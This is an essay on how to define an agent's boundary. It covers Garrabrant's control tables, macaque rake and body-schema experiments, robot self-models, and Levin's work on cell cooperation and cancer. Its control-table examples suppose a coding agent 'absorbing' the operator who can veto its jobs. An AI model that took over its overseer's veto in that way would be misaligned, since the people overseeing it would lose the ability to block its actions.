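All of these follow from a general result in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, a 2020 post by Garrabrant, except in degenerate cases such as a table with no rows or columns. Suppose every option in table C has a counterpart in table D, every column of D has a counterpart in C, and matching options and columns always lead to the same world. Then D's agent controls everything that C's agent controls. If every entry in a row of C is in *S*, every entry in the matching row of D is too, because each of those entries also appears in the row of C.

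These results show that control is not lost, but it may not increase either. For example, an option that duplicates an old one adds no control. Control increases when an agent that could only ensure an outcome becomes able to prevent it, or the reverse. Garrabrant originally claimed that the supervisor in the last row of the table would control only what one of the two agents already controlled, but withdrew the claim after a reader, Ramana Kumar, found a counterexample. In essentially Kumar's example, one agent can ensure that a door opens but not that it shuts, and another can ensure that it shuts but not that it opens. Neither agent controls the door, but a supervisor who chooses between them does. The same supervisor would not control the job, because the coding agent and the operator can each prevent it but neither can ensure it. Controlling the job requires a team, in which both act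 at once.

The requirement that the columns stay the same is easy to break, and when it is broken, an agent can become more powerful yet lose control of something it used to control. For example, a coding agent that rents a server gains options, but it may also expose itself to an intruder who can delete its files. The intruder adds a column in which a certain file is gone whatever the agent chooses, so the agent no longer controls whether that file exists. The results don't cover this case because the environment has gained columns as well as the agent gaining rows.

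Control can also shrink as an agent uses it. An agent that makes a binding commitment removes some of its own options, or rows. The passage of time has a similar effect. In Shah's example of a chess game, Alice controls all her moves at the start. By her third move she can no longer control the first two, though she can now observe her opponent's replies. Each move she makes becomes part of the environment in which she chooses her next one.

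### The meteor

Garrabrant himself raises a serious problem for the definition, using the example of a person who may or may not carry an umbrella and a meteor that may strike before that person is born. In the job example, this means adding a column in which a meteor destroys the data centre before the agent starts. In that column, every option leads to the same world, *m*. Any outcome that the agent can ensure must include *m*, and any outcome that it can prevent must exclude *m*, so there is no outcome that it can both ensure and prevent. The agent therefore doesn't control the job, or even whether it submits one. Absorbing the operator, or even the server and the power grid, doesn't help as long as the meteor column remains.

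If the meteor struck just after the agent's choice, and the worlds recorded that choice, the new column would contain two different worlds, so the agent would still control whether it submits.

One reply is to drop the requirement that the agent can also prevent the outcome, and count whatever it can ensure. Even with the meteor in the table, an agent that has absorbed the operator can ensure that the job runs *if no meteor strikes*. Garrabrant mentions this option, but it would draw the boundary of a self poorly, since a forest would count as part of any arsonist who could set it on fire.

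His other reply is to restrict the environments. An operation called assuming deletes columns, and once the meteor column is gone the original agent again controls whether it submits a job. People do much the same when they say that a driver controls her speed and take working brakes for granted. But nothing in the operation limits it to meteors, and the original agent's control depends on which columns remain:

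| Columns in the table | Controls whether it submits? | Controls whether the job runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Allow, block, meteor | No | No |
| Allow, block | Yes | No |
| Allow | Yes | Yes |

The program, its permissions and the operator are the same in all three rows. If the size of a self depends on what it controls, it also depends on which environments are left out. A claim that an agent has grown is therefore incomplete without a list of the environments considered, and a comparison between two agents, or between one agent's past and present, has to use the same environments.

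An obvious way to choose which environments to ignore is by probability, which Garrabrant and colleagues leave for further work. One could ignore every environment less likely than, say, 1 percent. That would exclude the meteor, but it would also exclude the veto of an operator who has blocked one job in a thousand, and the agent would then count as controlling the job. The operator may have blocked so few jobs because almost all of them were harmless. If the agent submitted a dangerous one, he might well block it, but a threshold based on past jobs would have excluded the environment in which he does.

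## Monkeys, people and robots that add a tool to the body

A table of options can show what an agent would gain from a tool, but an animal that picks up a stick has to steer its far end straight away. Animals guide their movements with a body schema, a mostly unconscious model of the body's shape, posture and reach. Psychologists distinguish it from the body image, a person's conscious perception of their own body's size and shape. According to *Against cortical reorganisation*, a sceptical review of research on how brains adapt, the neurologists Henry Head and Gordon Holmes suggested in 1911 that the body schema can include any object that matters to our movements, even the feather on a woman's hat. If they were right, something like absorption happens in the brain, and experimenters can measure when it occurs and what undoes it.

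### A rake in a monkey's hand

The best-known test is *Coding of modified body schema during tool use by macaque postcentral neurones* (1996), in which Atsushi Iriki, Michio Tanaka and Yoshiaki Iwamura trained two macaque monkeys to rake in food that lay beyond their reach. Macaques rarely use tools in the wild, and they need about two weeks to learn this. The researchers then recorded from single neurons in a part of the brain where signals from touch and sight come together. Some neurons there are bimodal, meaning they respond to both senses. A typical one fires when something touches the monkey's hand and when the monkey sees something approach the hand. The neuron's visual field is the region of space where seeing something makes it fire. This field moves with the hand and stays in place when the monkey moves only its eyes.

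To map a neuron's visual field, an experimenter moved a small object, usually food, towards the hand and away from it, and marked where the object was whenever the neuron fired. In *Tools for the body (schema)*, Maravita and Iriki report that after a monkey had raked in food for five minutes, some neurons that respond to touch on the hand also responded to objects along the whole length of the rake. Neurons that respond to touch around the shoulder and neck normally have visual fields that cover everything within the arm's reach, and these fields grew to cover everything within the rake's reach. Neurons that respond to touch on the fingers did not change. Maravita and Iriki suggest this is because a rake works like a longer forearm but cannot pinch as fingers do.

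The visual fields did not change when a monkey only held the rake. According to *The parietal lobe evolution and the emergence of material culture*, the growth faded once the monkey went back to taking food with its hand.

*Self-images in the video monitor coded by monkey intraparietal neurons* (Iriki, Tanaka and colleagues, 2001) reports a follow-up experiment with more animals and more precise tracking of the moving object. The researchers recorded from 2,560 neurons in four monkeys and analysed the 261 that were bimodal. Of these, 227 had visual fields around the hand when the monkey looked at it directly. The researchers then hid the table behind a panel, so that the monkey could see its hand only on a video screen. Now 62 of the 227 responded when an object approached the *image* of the hand. Since the monkey might have heard the object or felt the air move, the researchers also filmed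 an object in the next room and added it to the picture, and 46 of the 62 still responded. When the researchers enlarged, shrank or shifted the hand on the screen while the real hand lay still, the visual fields of all 46 changed to match.

The monkeys behaved as if the hand on the screen were their own. If a snake appeared beside it, they pulled their real hands away. If a spot of laser light landed on it, they tried to pick the spot off with the other hand. In another test, the researchers erased everything on the screen except a bright spot at the tip of the rake, like a cursor, and the neurons' visual fields formed around the spot. So these neurons can respond to something separate from the body as they respond to the hand, but it has to move in time with the body. The monkeys learned to use the screen only when it showed their movements without delay. The change was far from complete,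 because nearly three quarters of the neurons with fields around the real hand did not respond in the same way to its image.

Related work suggests that some neurons respond more to what a tool accomplishes than to how the hand moves. In monkeys trained to use pliers, neurons in the motor areas that fire when the hand grasps something also fired when the pliers grasped it, even with reverse pliers, which close when the fingers open. Likewise, a monkey that can use both kinds of pliers controls whether the jaws close, although the two kinds require opposite finger movements.

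### What the monkeys' neurons might have been tracking

*Against cortical reorganisation* raises several doubts about the 1996 experiment. The object that approached the hand was food, so the neurons might have fired because the monkey expected to eat. When the researchers used an inedible object, the responses disappeared. The researchers had immobilised the monkey's hand, but they did not record small muscle contractions, which could also have made the neurons fire. They also did not measure whether the growth of a visual field matched the extra reach the rake gave.

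The comparison with passive holding does not fully answer the point about food, because a monkey that has just spent five minutes raking in distant pellets has more reason to expect food from far away than one that has just sat holding a rake. The video experiment deals with this better, since a larger picture of a hand gives the monkey no reason to expect more food. But a piece of food was still the most effective object, and the visual fields in that experiment show how the brain treats an image of a hand, which does not establish that it treats a rake as an arm.

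Another objection concerns what the measurements show. *Tool-use*, a review of work on tools and the body, interprets them as a change in peripersonal space, the space around the body within which a person or animal can act on things. A monkey with a rake can reach pellets that were previously too far away, so its brain begins to treat them as near. That could happen without any change in the brain's model of the arm. A control-defined self can grow in two ways. It can gain control of more things around it, such as the pellets, or it can gain a new part that it uses to control things, such as the rake. The neurons' visual fields could reflect either kind of growth.

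### A stick that makes a distant line near

Some of the best evidence in people comes from brain damage. Patients with neglect ignore things on one side, usually the left after damage to the right half of the brain. If such a patient tries to mark the middle of a line, the mark lands too far to the right. Anna Berti and Francesca Frassinetti (2000) studied a patient, P.P., who had this problem only with things close to her body. Maravita and Iriki describe the results:

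| Where the line was | What P.P. used | Where she put the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Within reach | Her hand | Too far to the right |
| Out of reach | A laser pointer | In the right place |
| Out of reach | A long stick | Too far to the right |

The distant line was equally far away in the last two rows. Berti and Frassinetti concluded that the stick made the distant space reachable, so P.P.'s brain processed it with the damaged system it uses for near space. Practice or extra effort is unlikely to explain this result, because either should have made her more accurate, and she was less accurate with the stick.

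Another patient, however, made larger errors with a stick than with a laser pointer at both distances. That patient's errors depended mainly on whether the patient reached for the line or pointed at it, and distance made little difference. One patient is also weak evidence for a general claim, since stroke damage varies from person to person.

Patients with a condition called extinction provide a similar test. They can feel a touch on the left hand by itself, but may miss it if a light flashes on the right at the same moment. They miss more touches when the flash is close to the right hand than when it is far away. One such patient, B.V., missed more touches when he reached with a stick to the place where a distant light flashed, as if the light were now near his hand. The stick made no difference when it lay on the table away from his hand. Alessandro Farnè and colleagues found the effect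 in their patients only after practice with the tool. After the patients rested, holding the tool without using it, they missed as many touches as they had before the practice.

Tools also change how healthy people locate touch. When both hands are tapped in quick succession, people can usually tell which tap came first, but they make more mistakes with their arms crossed. They make the same mistakes with uncrossed arms if they hold two crossed sticks and are tapped on the sticks' tips. *Body ownership and agency altered by an electromyographically controlled robotic arm* describes a version of this experiment with drumsticks, and another in which amputees felt touches as coming from the tip of a prosthetic arm.

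People can also feel where along a tool something has touched it. Luke Miller and colleagues (2018) had people hold a wooden rod and report where an object struck it. The participants located the blows accurately, much as they could on their own skin. The rod vibrates differently depending on where it is struck, and the hand feels the difference. A later experiment using recordings of brain activity found that the brain processes the location of a touch similarly on a hand-held stick and on the arm. *Against cortical reorganisation* disputes the significance of these findings because the signals still come from the skin of the hand. The brain may be interpreting what the hand feels without treating the stick as part of the body.

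### Reaching with an arm that seems longer

Most of these experiments measure how people perceive the space around them or where they feel a touch. In *Tool-use induces morphological updating of the body schema*, Cardinali, Frassinetti and colleagues instead measured how people moved their empty hands before and after picking things up with a mechanical grabber that lengthened the arm. After using the grabber, people moved more slowly and in a pattern that the researchers interpreted as that of a longer arm. When people pointed to places where an experimenter had touched their arm, they also placed those points farther apart than before.

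Michael Arbib, who models how brains control movement, offered other explanations in The Scientist's *Tool use alters brain's map of body*. He argued that people who have just put down a tool may move more slowly because they are less confident. In the pointing test, their sense of the space around them may have changed, rather than their sense of the arm. Cardinali replied that the task was simple and that participants could do it without learning. Angelo Maravita added that the movements were quite precise and that only the features linked to arm length had changed. Maravita's reply is a good answer to the point about confidence, since hesitation would probably affect other features of the movement too, but it is a weaker answer to the point about space.

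### Near space that moves to the tip

A tool might change near space in several ways, with different implications for where an agent ends. *Tool use moves the peri-personal space from the hand to the tip* describes three possibilities that the psychologist Nicholas Holmes proposed. In *extension*, the near space around the hand stretches along the whole tool. In *addition*, near space covers the areas around the hand and the tool's working end, but not the shaft between them. In *projection*, near space moves from the hand to the working end. On that last account, picking up a rake moves the region that the brain treats as near without making the person larger.

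To choose between these possibilities, Holmes and others used a task in which people hold a long tool in each hand and feel a brief vibration at the thumb or the forefinger. They press a pedal to report which finger felt it, and try to ignore a light that flashes in an upper or a lower position near the handle, the middle or the tip of the tool. A light whose position doesn't match the finger slows people down or causes mistakes. The more it interferes, the more closely the brain seems to connect that place with the hand. If near space stretched along the whole tool, a light in the middle should interfere at least as much as a light at the tip.

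In one experiment, people who had been working with the tips or shafts of their tools showed more interference when the light was at the tip than when it was in the middle. People who had worked with the handles showed the most interference near their hands, and less the farther away the light was. These results count against simple extension. They fit addition or projection, but they could also arise because people pay attention to the part of a tool that does the work, which doesn't require the brain to treat that part as part of the body.

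In 2012, Holmes re-analysed seven experiments that used this task and again found that tools do not literally extend the space near the hand. But the effects were small and the experiments had low statistical power, so they could easily have missed a real effect. He also questioned whether the task can test the idea at all. His re-analysis weakens the claim that a tool lengthens the body, but it doesn't establish that attention explains everything. For example, attention at the tip of a grabber would not obviously change how someone reaches after putting it down.

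In newer experiments, using a tool changed some measures but not others. In *Practice-dependent changes in body representation but not in reaching distance*, practising with a virtual tool changed people's representation of their own body but not the distance at which they judged things reachable. In *Disentangling Action from Social Space*, using a real rake changed the reachable distance but not the distance at which people felt comfortable with another person. According to the systematic review *Body Schema plasticity of the arm*, the effects depend on the tool's shape and on how people use it during training.

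Near space also has no sharp edge. *Adult age differences in the modulation of peripersonal space after tool use* describes it as graded, because the link between sight and touch is strongest close to the body and weakens gradually with distance. If an experimenter reports that near space ends 60 centimetres from the hand, that limit is a chosen point in a gradual decline.

### Where control and the body schema come apart

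The body schema is a poor substitute for a list of what an agent controls. In several of these experiments, it either includes things the agent doesn't control or leaves out things it does.

| Situation | Does the agent control the thing? | Does the brain treat it, or the space it reaches, as closer to the body? |
|---|---|---|
| A monkey rakes in food | Yes | Yes |
| A monkey holds a rake without using it | Probably, if it can lift or drop the rake | No |
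| P.P. aims a laser pointer at a distant line | Yes, she chooses where the dot goes | No |
| P.P. touches the same line with a stick | Yes, she chooses where the tip goes | Yes |
| Someone feels touches on the hand in time with distant sounds | No | Yes |

The second row is the main reason to say that use matters more than possession. Control depends on what an agent *could* do, so a rake can be part of a monkey's control-defined self while the monkey sits still. The brain seems to include the rake only after recent practice. Making the definition match the brain would require adding a condition about use, and the self would then shrink whenever the agent put a tool down or fell asleep.

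The laser pointer shows that using a tool is not enough either. P.P. used it well, but her brain treated it differently from the stick. This may be because a dot of light does not push back when it reaches a line, as the tip of a stick does. The monkeys' neurons did respond to a bright spot that the animals could see only on a screen, but the monkeys had spent weeks learning to work that way and still held a real rake.

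In the last row, the brain treats distant space as near even though the person controls nothing there. In *Extending peripersonal space representation without tool-use*, Serino, Canzoneri and colleagues (2015) tested the idea that a tool matters mainly because it makes distant events coincide with feelings in the hand. They expanded the space that the brain treats as near without using a tool, by presenting touches on the hand and distant sounds at the same time. Such timing is normally a good clue to control, but it can mislead, as it would in the earlier example of a conveyor belt that runs on the same schedule as a robot arm.

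### A robot that finds its body by timing

Engineers have built robots that rely on the same clue. Kevin Gold and Brian Scassellati at Yale programmed a humanoid robot called Nico to sort what it saw into itself, other agents and objects. For each thing, Nico's program compared three explanations of how it had moved. If the thing is part of Nico, it should move when Nico's motors run and rest when they stop. If it is another agent, it moves on its own schedule and tends to keep moving once it has started. If it is an object, it moves only now and then, at random. The program chose the explanation that made the whole series of movements most probable.

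Suppose Nico runs its motors for five moments and then rests for five (the figures are invented), and something in view moves only during the first five.

| Explanation | Assumed behaviour | Probability of what Nico saw |
|---|---|---|
| Part of Nico | It matches the motors 90 percent of the time | 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 |
| Another agent | It carries on as before 80 percent of the time | 0.5 × 0.8⁸ × 0.2 ≈ 0.017 |
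| An object | It moves half the time, at random | 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 |

Nico would conclude that it was looking at part of itself, since that explanation makes the movements about 20 times as probable as the next best one. If the thing had rested for the first five moments and moved for the last five, the probability in the top row would have dropped to 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. The other two probabilities would have stayed the same, and Nico would have concluded that the thing was another agent.

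After watching its own arm for a few minutes, the robot Nico classed its reflection in a mirror as itself and the experimenter as another agent. A test based on timing would also class a sleeve, a shadow or a stick in the robot's hand as the robot itself. In this respect Nico is less selective than the monkeys, whose neurons did not respond to a rake that they merely held. A person who copied all the robot's movements quickly enough would also pass for part of it, unless the robot made comparisons that could detect the delay.

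*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of robots that keep improving after deployment, describes a later robot that identifies whatever moves in response to its commands as its own body. The robot then builds a three-dimensional model of that body, which it can use to reach for things, plan routes around obstacles and imitate people.

### Adding a tool to a learned body

A robot that knows a stick moves with its arm still has to learn where the tip will go before it can use the stick. Nabeshima, Kuniyoshi and Lungarella (2006) proposed that a robot could learn this when the tip bumps into something, because it sees the contact at the tip and feels it in its hand at the same time. It can then adjust its body schema so that the tip of the stick becomes, in effect, the end of its arm.

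Nishide and colleagues, and later Takahashi and colleagues, developed tool-body assimilation models. A robot first moved its empty hand about, much as a baby does, while a neural network learned how each movement changed what the robot saw. The robot then did the same with different tools. For each tool, the network kept what it had learned about the arm and learned only a small addition that captured how the tool changed the results. The design makes the change reversible, because the robot can go back to its bare hand by dropping the addition.

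Humanoid robots with artificial muscles can gain a body part in much the same way. *Characteristics, Management, and Utilization of Muscles in Musculoskeletal Humanoids* (2026) describes how engineers add a muscle to a robot that needs more force for a task. The robot's body schema is a neural network with one set of values for each muscle, so a new muscle requires a larger network. The engineers build one, copy the old connections into it, and have the robot move at random so that the network can learn the new ones. As it learns, they preserve the relationships it had already learned between the original muscles and the joints. The robot can command the new muscle as soon as it is connected, but can't use it dependably until it has learned what the muscle does. By the standard of dependable control, the robot therefore absorbs the muscle at some point during those random movements.

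### When the body breaks

The same robots can also detect a torn muscle, because the body schema's predictions stop matching the sensor readings. They then mask that muscle, which removes it from the schema, and keep using the others. *Diffusion-Based Body Schema Learning Enabling Abnormal-State Adaptation in Musculoskeletal Robots* (2026) applies a newer kind of neural network to torn muscles and jammed motors, so far in simulation. In these robots, a part leaves the schema when it stops behaving as predicted, even though it is still attached.

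Prediction errors do not show *which* part has changed, though. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* describes a robot with twelve motorised joints that used a single camera mounted on its body to learn how it moves, with no prior description of its shape. It can detect a damaged leg by comparing what it expects to see with what it sees. But the camera is also part of the body, so, as the survey points out, the body both changes and supplies the measurements that reveal the change. If the camera slipped by a few degrees, the view would differ from what the robot expected even if every leg was undamaged.

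Many such systems also start with more help than they seem to. *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) defines a robot self-model as a general representation of the robot's shape and structure that it can acquire at any time without human intervention. This is useful because a model that engineers write by hand becomes less accurate as joints wear out or break. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) examines a method that builds a self-model from pictures of the robot in different poses. The original experiments used a plain white background, which made it easy to cut out the robot's silhouette. The experimenters had therefore already separated the robot from its surroundings, and the robot only had to work out how the parts inside the outline were connected. *Robust Visual Embodiment* adds clutter and noise to the pictures, along with software to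 clean them up and find the robot in them.

A robot can recover from damage without revising its model of its body. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) distinguishes self-modelling, in which a robot learns how its changed body works, from methods that adjust its behaviour directly until it succeeds again. A robot that has lost a foot may limp effectively without a body schema to represent the loss, even though what it controls and what it does have both changed. This is another reason not to look for an agent's boundary only in its model of itself.

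### Carried, attached and owned

Robots that handle many tools work better if they keep some separation between tool and body. *Know Your Body* (2026) describes a robot arm controlled by a vision-language model, an AI model that handles both images and text. The system stores the permanent shape of the arm's end separately from whatever is currently attached to it, and combines the two to calculate where the working tip is. It keeps numbered versions of its body model and uses a single version throughout each attempt at a task. If the robot later discovers that its body model was wrong, it can reinterpret an old attempt. For example, the record would still show that a cup fell over, but the robot may now attribute the fall to a gripper two centimetres longer than it had believed.

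Loads raise a similar problem, because a heavy box and a worn joint both change how a robot moves and how it has to push, but the wear remains after the robot puts the box down. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* describes a system called SplitAdapter that represents load and wear separately. Its developers argue that earlier systems controlled the body less well under heavy loads because they lumped the two together.

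Brains may keep tools and body parts apart for similar reasons. *Against cortical reorganisation* cites brain scans of London litter pickers, who use a gripping tool all day. When the litter pickers watched videos of hands and tools at work, their brains distinguished the gripper from a hand more sharply than novices' brains did. In scans of 32 people who use artificial limbs, the brain's visual areas did not represent the limbs as hands or as ordinary tools. These studies measured how people see tools, and the brain areas that control movement might treat tools differently. Still, if expertise made the brain treat a tool as a hand, the effect should have been easiest to see in these people.

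A change in the body schema also differs from a feeling that the tool belongs to the body. *Age-related differences in embodying a tool under visual deprivation* separates three effects that researchers often group together as "embodiment". The sense of ownership is a conscious feeling that an object is part of one's body. The sense of agency is the feeling of controlling what the object does. The third effect is a change in how someone moves or judges space, which experimenters can detect without asking about feelings. A woman who uses a grabber to reach a jar may feel that she controls its jaws, and may afterwards reach as if her arm were longer, without feeling that the jaws are part of her body.

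None of these effects makes the grabber legally hers, but knowing whose it is might still affect how her brain responds to it. *The contextual self* studies the ownership of objects as a separate influence on how people's brains represent near and far space. The robot arm system in *Know Your Body* needs the gripper's shape to find its tip, but the calculation doesn't depend on who owns the gripper.

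## Cells that join into a larger self

Many of the cells in an animal's body can survive and divide without the rest of it, and their distant ancestors all lived alone. Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, has tried to explain how such cells became parts of a single individual. In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019), he proposes that a self extends as far in space and time as the events it can measure, model and try to affect. This boundary expands when cells join and shrinks when they separate, which can happen within one animal's life.

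Levin describes cells as having goals in the engineering sense, in which even a thermostat has a goal. It measures a room's temperature, compares it with a setting and switches the heater on or off until the two match. A cell regulates its own chemistry in a similar way, and a tissue can regulate its shape. For example, when experimenters rearranged the faces of tadpoles, the eyes and jaws moved along unusual paths and stopped once they had formed a largely normal frog's face. Levin makes no claim here about what, if anything, cells experience.

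### The cognitive light cone

In physics, an event's light cone contains everything that light from the event could reach and everything from which light could have reached it. Levin's cognitive light cone is a similar diagram of a living thing's goals. Space runs across the page and time runs up it, with the organism at the centre. The part below the centre shows how far back the organism remembers, the part above shows how far ahead it can anticipate, and the width shows how far away it can sense events and try to change them.

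| | Memory | Anticipation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | A moment | A moment | The fluid around it |
| Dog | Much longer | Less than two weeks | Its neighbourhood, but not several miles away |
| Person | About a century | Decades | Sometimes the whole planet or beyond |

Levin's drawing has a tick in place of the bacterium. The bacterium's row here is based on his remarks on how bacteria find food. They compare the amount of a nutrient they sense now with the amount they sensed a moment ago, which lets them travel towards more of it. All these sizes are rough estimates. Levin calls the diagram semi-quantitative and leaves it to future work to fill it in with behavioural data from real organisms, AI systems and cancer cells.

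### Signals without a return address

Every cell maintains a voltage across its outer membrane. In ordinary chemical signalling, one cell releases a molecule and another detects it with receptors on its surface, so the second cell can treat the signal as coming from outside. Gap junctions, by contrast, are channels that connect the inside of one cell directly to the inside of the next, and they let small molecules and changes in voltage spread through a tissue.

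Levin's 2022 paper *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* uses an injury to explain why this matters. Damage to one cell causes a burst of calcium, which passes through a gap junction into a neighbour. The calcium carries no mark of its origin, so the neighbour reacts as if it had been damaged itself. The signal is a kind of false memory for the neighbour but a true record for the group, since one of its members was injured.

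Joined cells have a larger version of each part of the thermostat's loop. They can measure conditions across a whole tissue, store a more complex target, and move or grow on a scale that changes the animal's anatomy. A single cell might correct its acidity, whereas when surgeons move a salamander limb to a new position, its cells change how many fingers they build to suit that position. Levin also argues that coupled cells cannot gain by cheating each other, because any harm one does to its neighbour comes back through the junction. In his view, they are as selfish as single-celled organisms but serve a larger self.

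Some embryos behave as if groups of cells make one decision. A frog embryo normally activates different genes on its left and right sides. When researchers disrupted the mechanisms that distinguish the two, each side became "left" or "right" at random, but all the cells on a side took on the same identity.

### Flatworms with two heads

Planarians are flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a thin slice. *Looking for keys in model organisms* (Rorot, 2026) describes an experiment in which Oviedo and colleagues cut off the worms' tails along with part of the body. They kept the worms briefly in octanol, which blocks gap junctions, and then let them regrow in plain water. In some worms, they also cut the nerve cords. Many worms grew a second head, and some grew a third. According to *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration*, two-headed worms cut again in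 plain water regrew two heads, long after the octanol had left their tissues.

Octanol can also change the shape of a head. In *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies*, treated pieces of another planarian species grew heads like those of other species. The drug was undetectable a few hours after the worms returned to plain water, and it does not alter their DNA.

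Levin concludes that a pattern of electrical signals stores part of the body plan. The worm experiments are strong evidence that something besides the DNA sequence stores it, since genetically unchanged animals kept the new plan through repeated cutting. It is less clear that the storage is electrical, because a gap-junction blocker also disrupts the passage of other small molecules. With the junctions blocked, the cells still cooperated to build a complete head rather than each working for itself, but the head was in the wrong place or had the wrong shape.

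### Cancer as a shrunken self

Levin explains cancer as the same process in reverse. A cell whose gap junctions close can no longer sense distant events in the body. It goes back to what its single-celled ancestors did, dividing as much as it can, moving to wherever conditions are best, and treating the rest of the body as its environment. Its self shrinks in time as well as space. Healthy tissues maintain a human body for up to about a century, while a tumour may kill the body, and itself, within a year. Levin also recognizes cases in between, such as teratomas, tumours that can contain teeth, hair and muscle.

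If he is right, changing the electrical communication between cells should be able to cause or suppress tumours without changing the cells' genes. His laboratory tried both in tadpoles of the frog *Xenopus laevis*. The researchers tried to cause tumours by depolarizing a particular group of cells, making the inside of each cell less negative. Pigment cells elsewhere in the tadpole then multiplied, changed shape and invaded blood vessels and soft tissue, although the animals were genetically normal.

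Chernet and Levin (2014), in *Transmembrane voltage potential of somatic cells controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis at long-range*, tried to suppress tumours by hyperpolarizing cells, which makes their insides more negative. They injected one cell of a 16-cell embryo with the instructions for a cancer-causing protein, which produces tumour-like growths in up to half of embryos. In some experiments, they also injected a distant cell with the instructions for a channel that hyperpolarizes it. The last column shows how much each treatment reduced the proportion of embryos with growths.

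| Cancer gene | How the researchers hyperpolarized cells | Embryos | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Xrel3* | Potassium channels in distant cells | 225 | 34.9% |
| *Gli1* | Potassium channels in distant cells | 292 | 29.4% |
| *KRAS* | Water rich in chloride | 349 | 37.5% |
| *KRAS* | Water rich in chloride, plus extra chloride channels in distant cells | 364 | 44.3% |

(For *Xrel3*, a caption in the paper gives 39.4 percent instead.) If 50 of every 100 embryos would otherwise have had growths, a 35 percent reduction leaves about 33 with growths. Embryos without growths often contained plenty of the cancer-causing protein, so the treatment did not work simply by removing it. The chloride-rich water surrounded the whole embryo, so the third row alone does not show whether the effect works at a distance. But when the researchers put a disabled version of the chloride channel in distant cells,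 the water no longer suppressed growths.

These experiments show that the voltage of distant cells affects tumour-like growth, but not that it does so by reconnecting isolated cells. To explain the effect, Chernet and Levin propose that voltage changes how butyrate moves in and out of cells, and that butyrate acts on an enzyme that regulates genes. Bacteria in the tadpole probably make the butyrate.

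The tadpoles' growths formed without being isolated from the healthy tissue around them. *Long-range gap junctional signaling controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis in Xenopus laevis embryos* tested growths caused by *KRAS* with a dye small enough to pass through gap junctions, and in all five cases the dye spread into the surrounding healthy tissue. Other evidence does link isolation to cancer. Levin cites experiments in which plastic barriers between cells caused tumours but the same plastic in powdered form did not, which suggests that the separation mattered more than the material. *Cancer Prevention and Therapy of Two Types of Gap Junctional Intercellular Communication–Deficient “Cancer Stem Cell”* discusses early recordings by Loewenstein and Kanno that linked cancer in rat liver cells to a lack of gap-junction communication, although the two researchers could not say whether the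 loss was a step towards cancer. Isolation may therefore be one route to cancer, but not the only one.

A cell's voltage does not show whether the cell has left the larger self. *The electrical tumor microenvironment* puts mature cells at about −40 to −100 millivolts and most cancer cells at 0 to −40, but healthy stem cells and dividing cells fall in the same range as cancer cells. According to *The Bioelectric Code*, depolarizing parts of cut planarians produced extra heads, not tumours.

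The pigment cells raise another difficulty. In any one tadpole, either all of them convert to the cancerous form or none do, which Levin cites as an example of cells deciding as a group. But if each cancer cell has gone back to working alone, it is odd that they all convert together.

### The reach of a goal and the reach of control

Levin's account has two boundaries. One encloses the parts that work together towards a goal, such as the cells of a limb. The other, the light cone, encloses the events that the goal concerns. Both grow when cells join, but one can grow without the other. For example, Levin mentions people who are troubled by the eventual fate of the sun. A person who starts to worry about this acquires a much larger light cone but no new parts.

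Neither boundary marks the limit of control. An agent's light cone includes anything it tries to affect, so a person who campaigns to cool the planet has a planetary light cone even if the temperature never changes. An agent can also control things that none of its goals concern. If an operator gives a coding agent a server that it never uses, the server is part of the agent's control-defined self but outside its light cone.

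The boundary around cooperating parts is closer to a boundary of control. An axolotl, a kind of salamander, regrows a whole limb wherever the limb is cut, so its tissues can ensure an outcome in many different circumstances. Control also requires the power to prevent that outcome, and it is less clear that the tissues can do this. The planarians grew two heads only after experimenters blocked their gap junctions, which suggests that the experimenters, not the worms' cells, controlled the number of heads.

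### What happens to the cell's own boundary

Levin sometimes writes that a cell's self grows to the size of the body, and sometimes that the joined cells form a new, larger individual. If control defines the self, only the second description can be right. A single liver cell can neither ensure nor prevent a healthy liver, but many cells together might, just as Jack and Kate could decide together, but not alone, whether to have a party. The individual cell's self may even shrink, because, as *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* points out, opening a gap junction gives the cell's neighbours the power to change its state. The merger therefore differs from a monkey picking up a rake or a firm buying its supplier, because no cell absorbs the others.

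The cells remain partly separate, because gap junctions can close and large molecules do not fit through them. Levin regards an organism as a set of nested selves, each of which lasts only as long as it restricts the flow of information from its neighbours. Cells that share too little do not form a larger self, while those that share too much become what he calls a "homogenous soup", without the differences between parts that a body needs.

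Cells can also leave the larger self. Levin's 2022 paper suggests adding merging and splitting to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in which two players do best as a pair by cooperating but each is tempted to betray the other. Players that merge can't betray each other unless they split again.

### Whether cells have goals

A light cone has no size until someone has identified a goal, so Levin's account depends on whether it makes sense to attribute goals to cells and tissues. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, think that Levin and others attribute goals too freely. They read this work, which includes *Cognition all the way down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025), as claiming that cells, tissues and organisms really have goals rather than merely acting as if they did.

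Bourrat and Barron propose that something is at least a candidate for having goals if it could maintain itself and reproduce for a time after being taken out of its place and put elsewhere in its normal environment. Many cells pass this test, as do most organisms and many colonies of bees or ants. Genes, most organs and most tissues fail. A skin graft, for example, dies unless it connects to a blood supply. When a part of the body fails the test, they would attribute any goal to the whole body.

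This is awkward for Levin, who thinks cells first acquire larger goals in tissues. However, the test measures whether something can live independently, and a group of cells that cannot might still correct errors in its own shape. The result also depends on the animal: planarian tissue, the source of some of Levin's best evidence, does unusually well because a thin slice can become a whole worm.

Bourrat and Barron accept talk of goals as a shorthand. Saying that the heart is for pumping blood can replace a long description of fluids, muscles and nerves. But they worry that it can hide the mechanism. Biologists once believed that worker bees serve their queen, which obscured the fact that the workers collectively control her. In the same way, describing a suppressed tumour as cells that have rejoined the body could lead researchers to overlook the role of butyrate.

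In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) defend attributing goals on practical grounds. They ask whether doing so leads to testable claims and helps researchers discover new capabilities, and they reject attempts to settle the matter by definition. Bourrat and Barron agree that assuming a goal can suggest good hypotheses, but they deny that this makes the goal more than a useful assumption.

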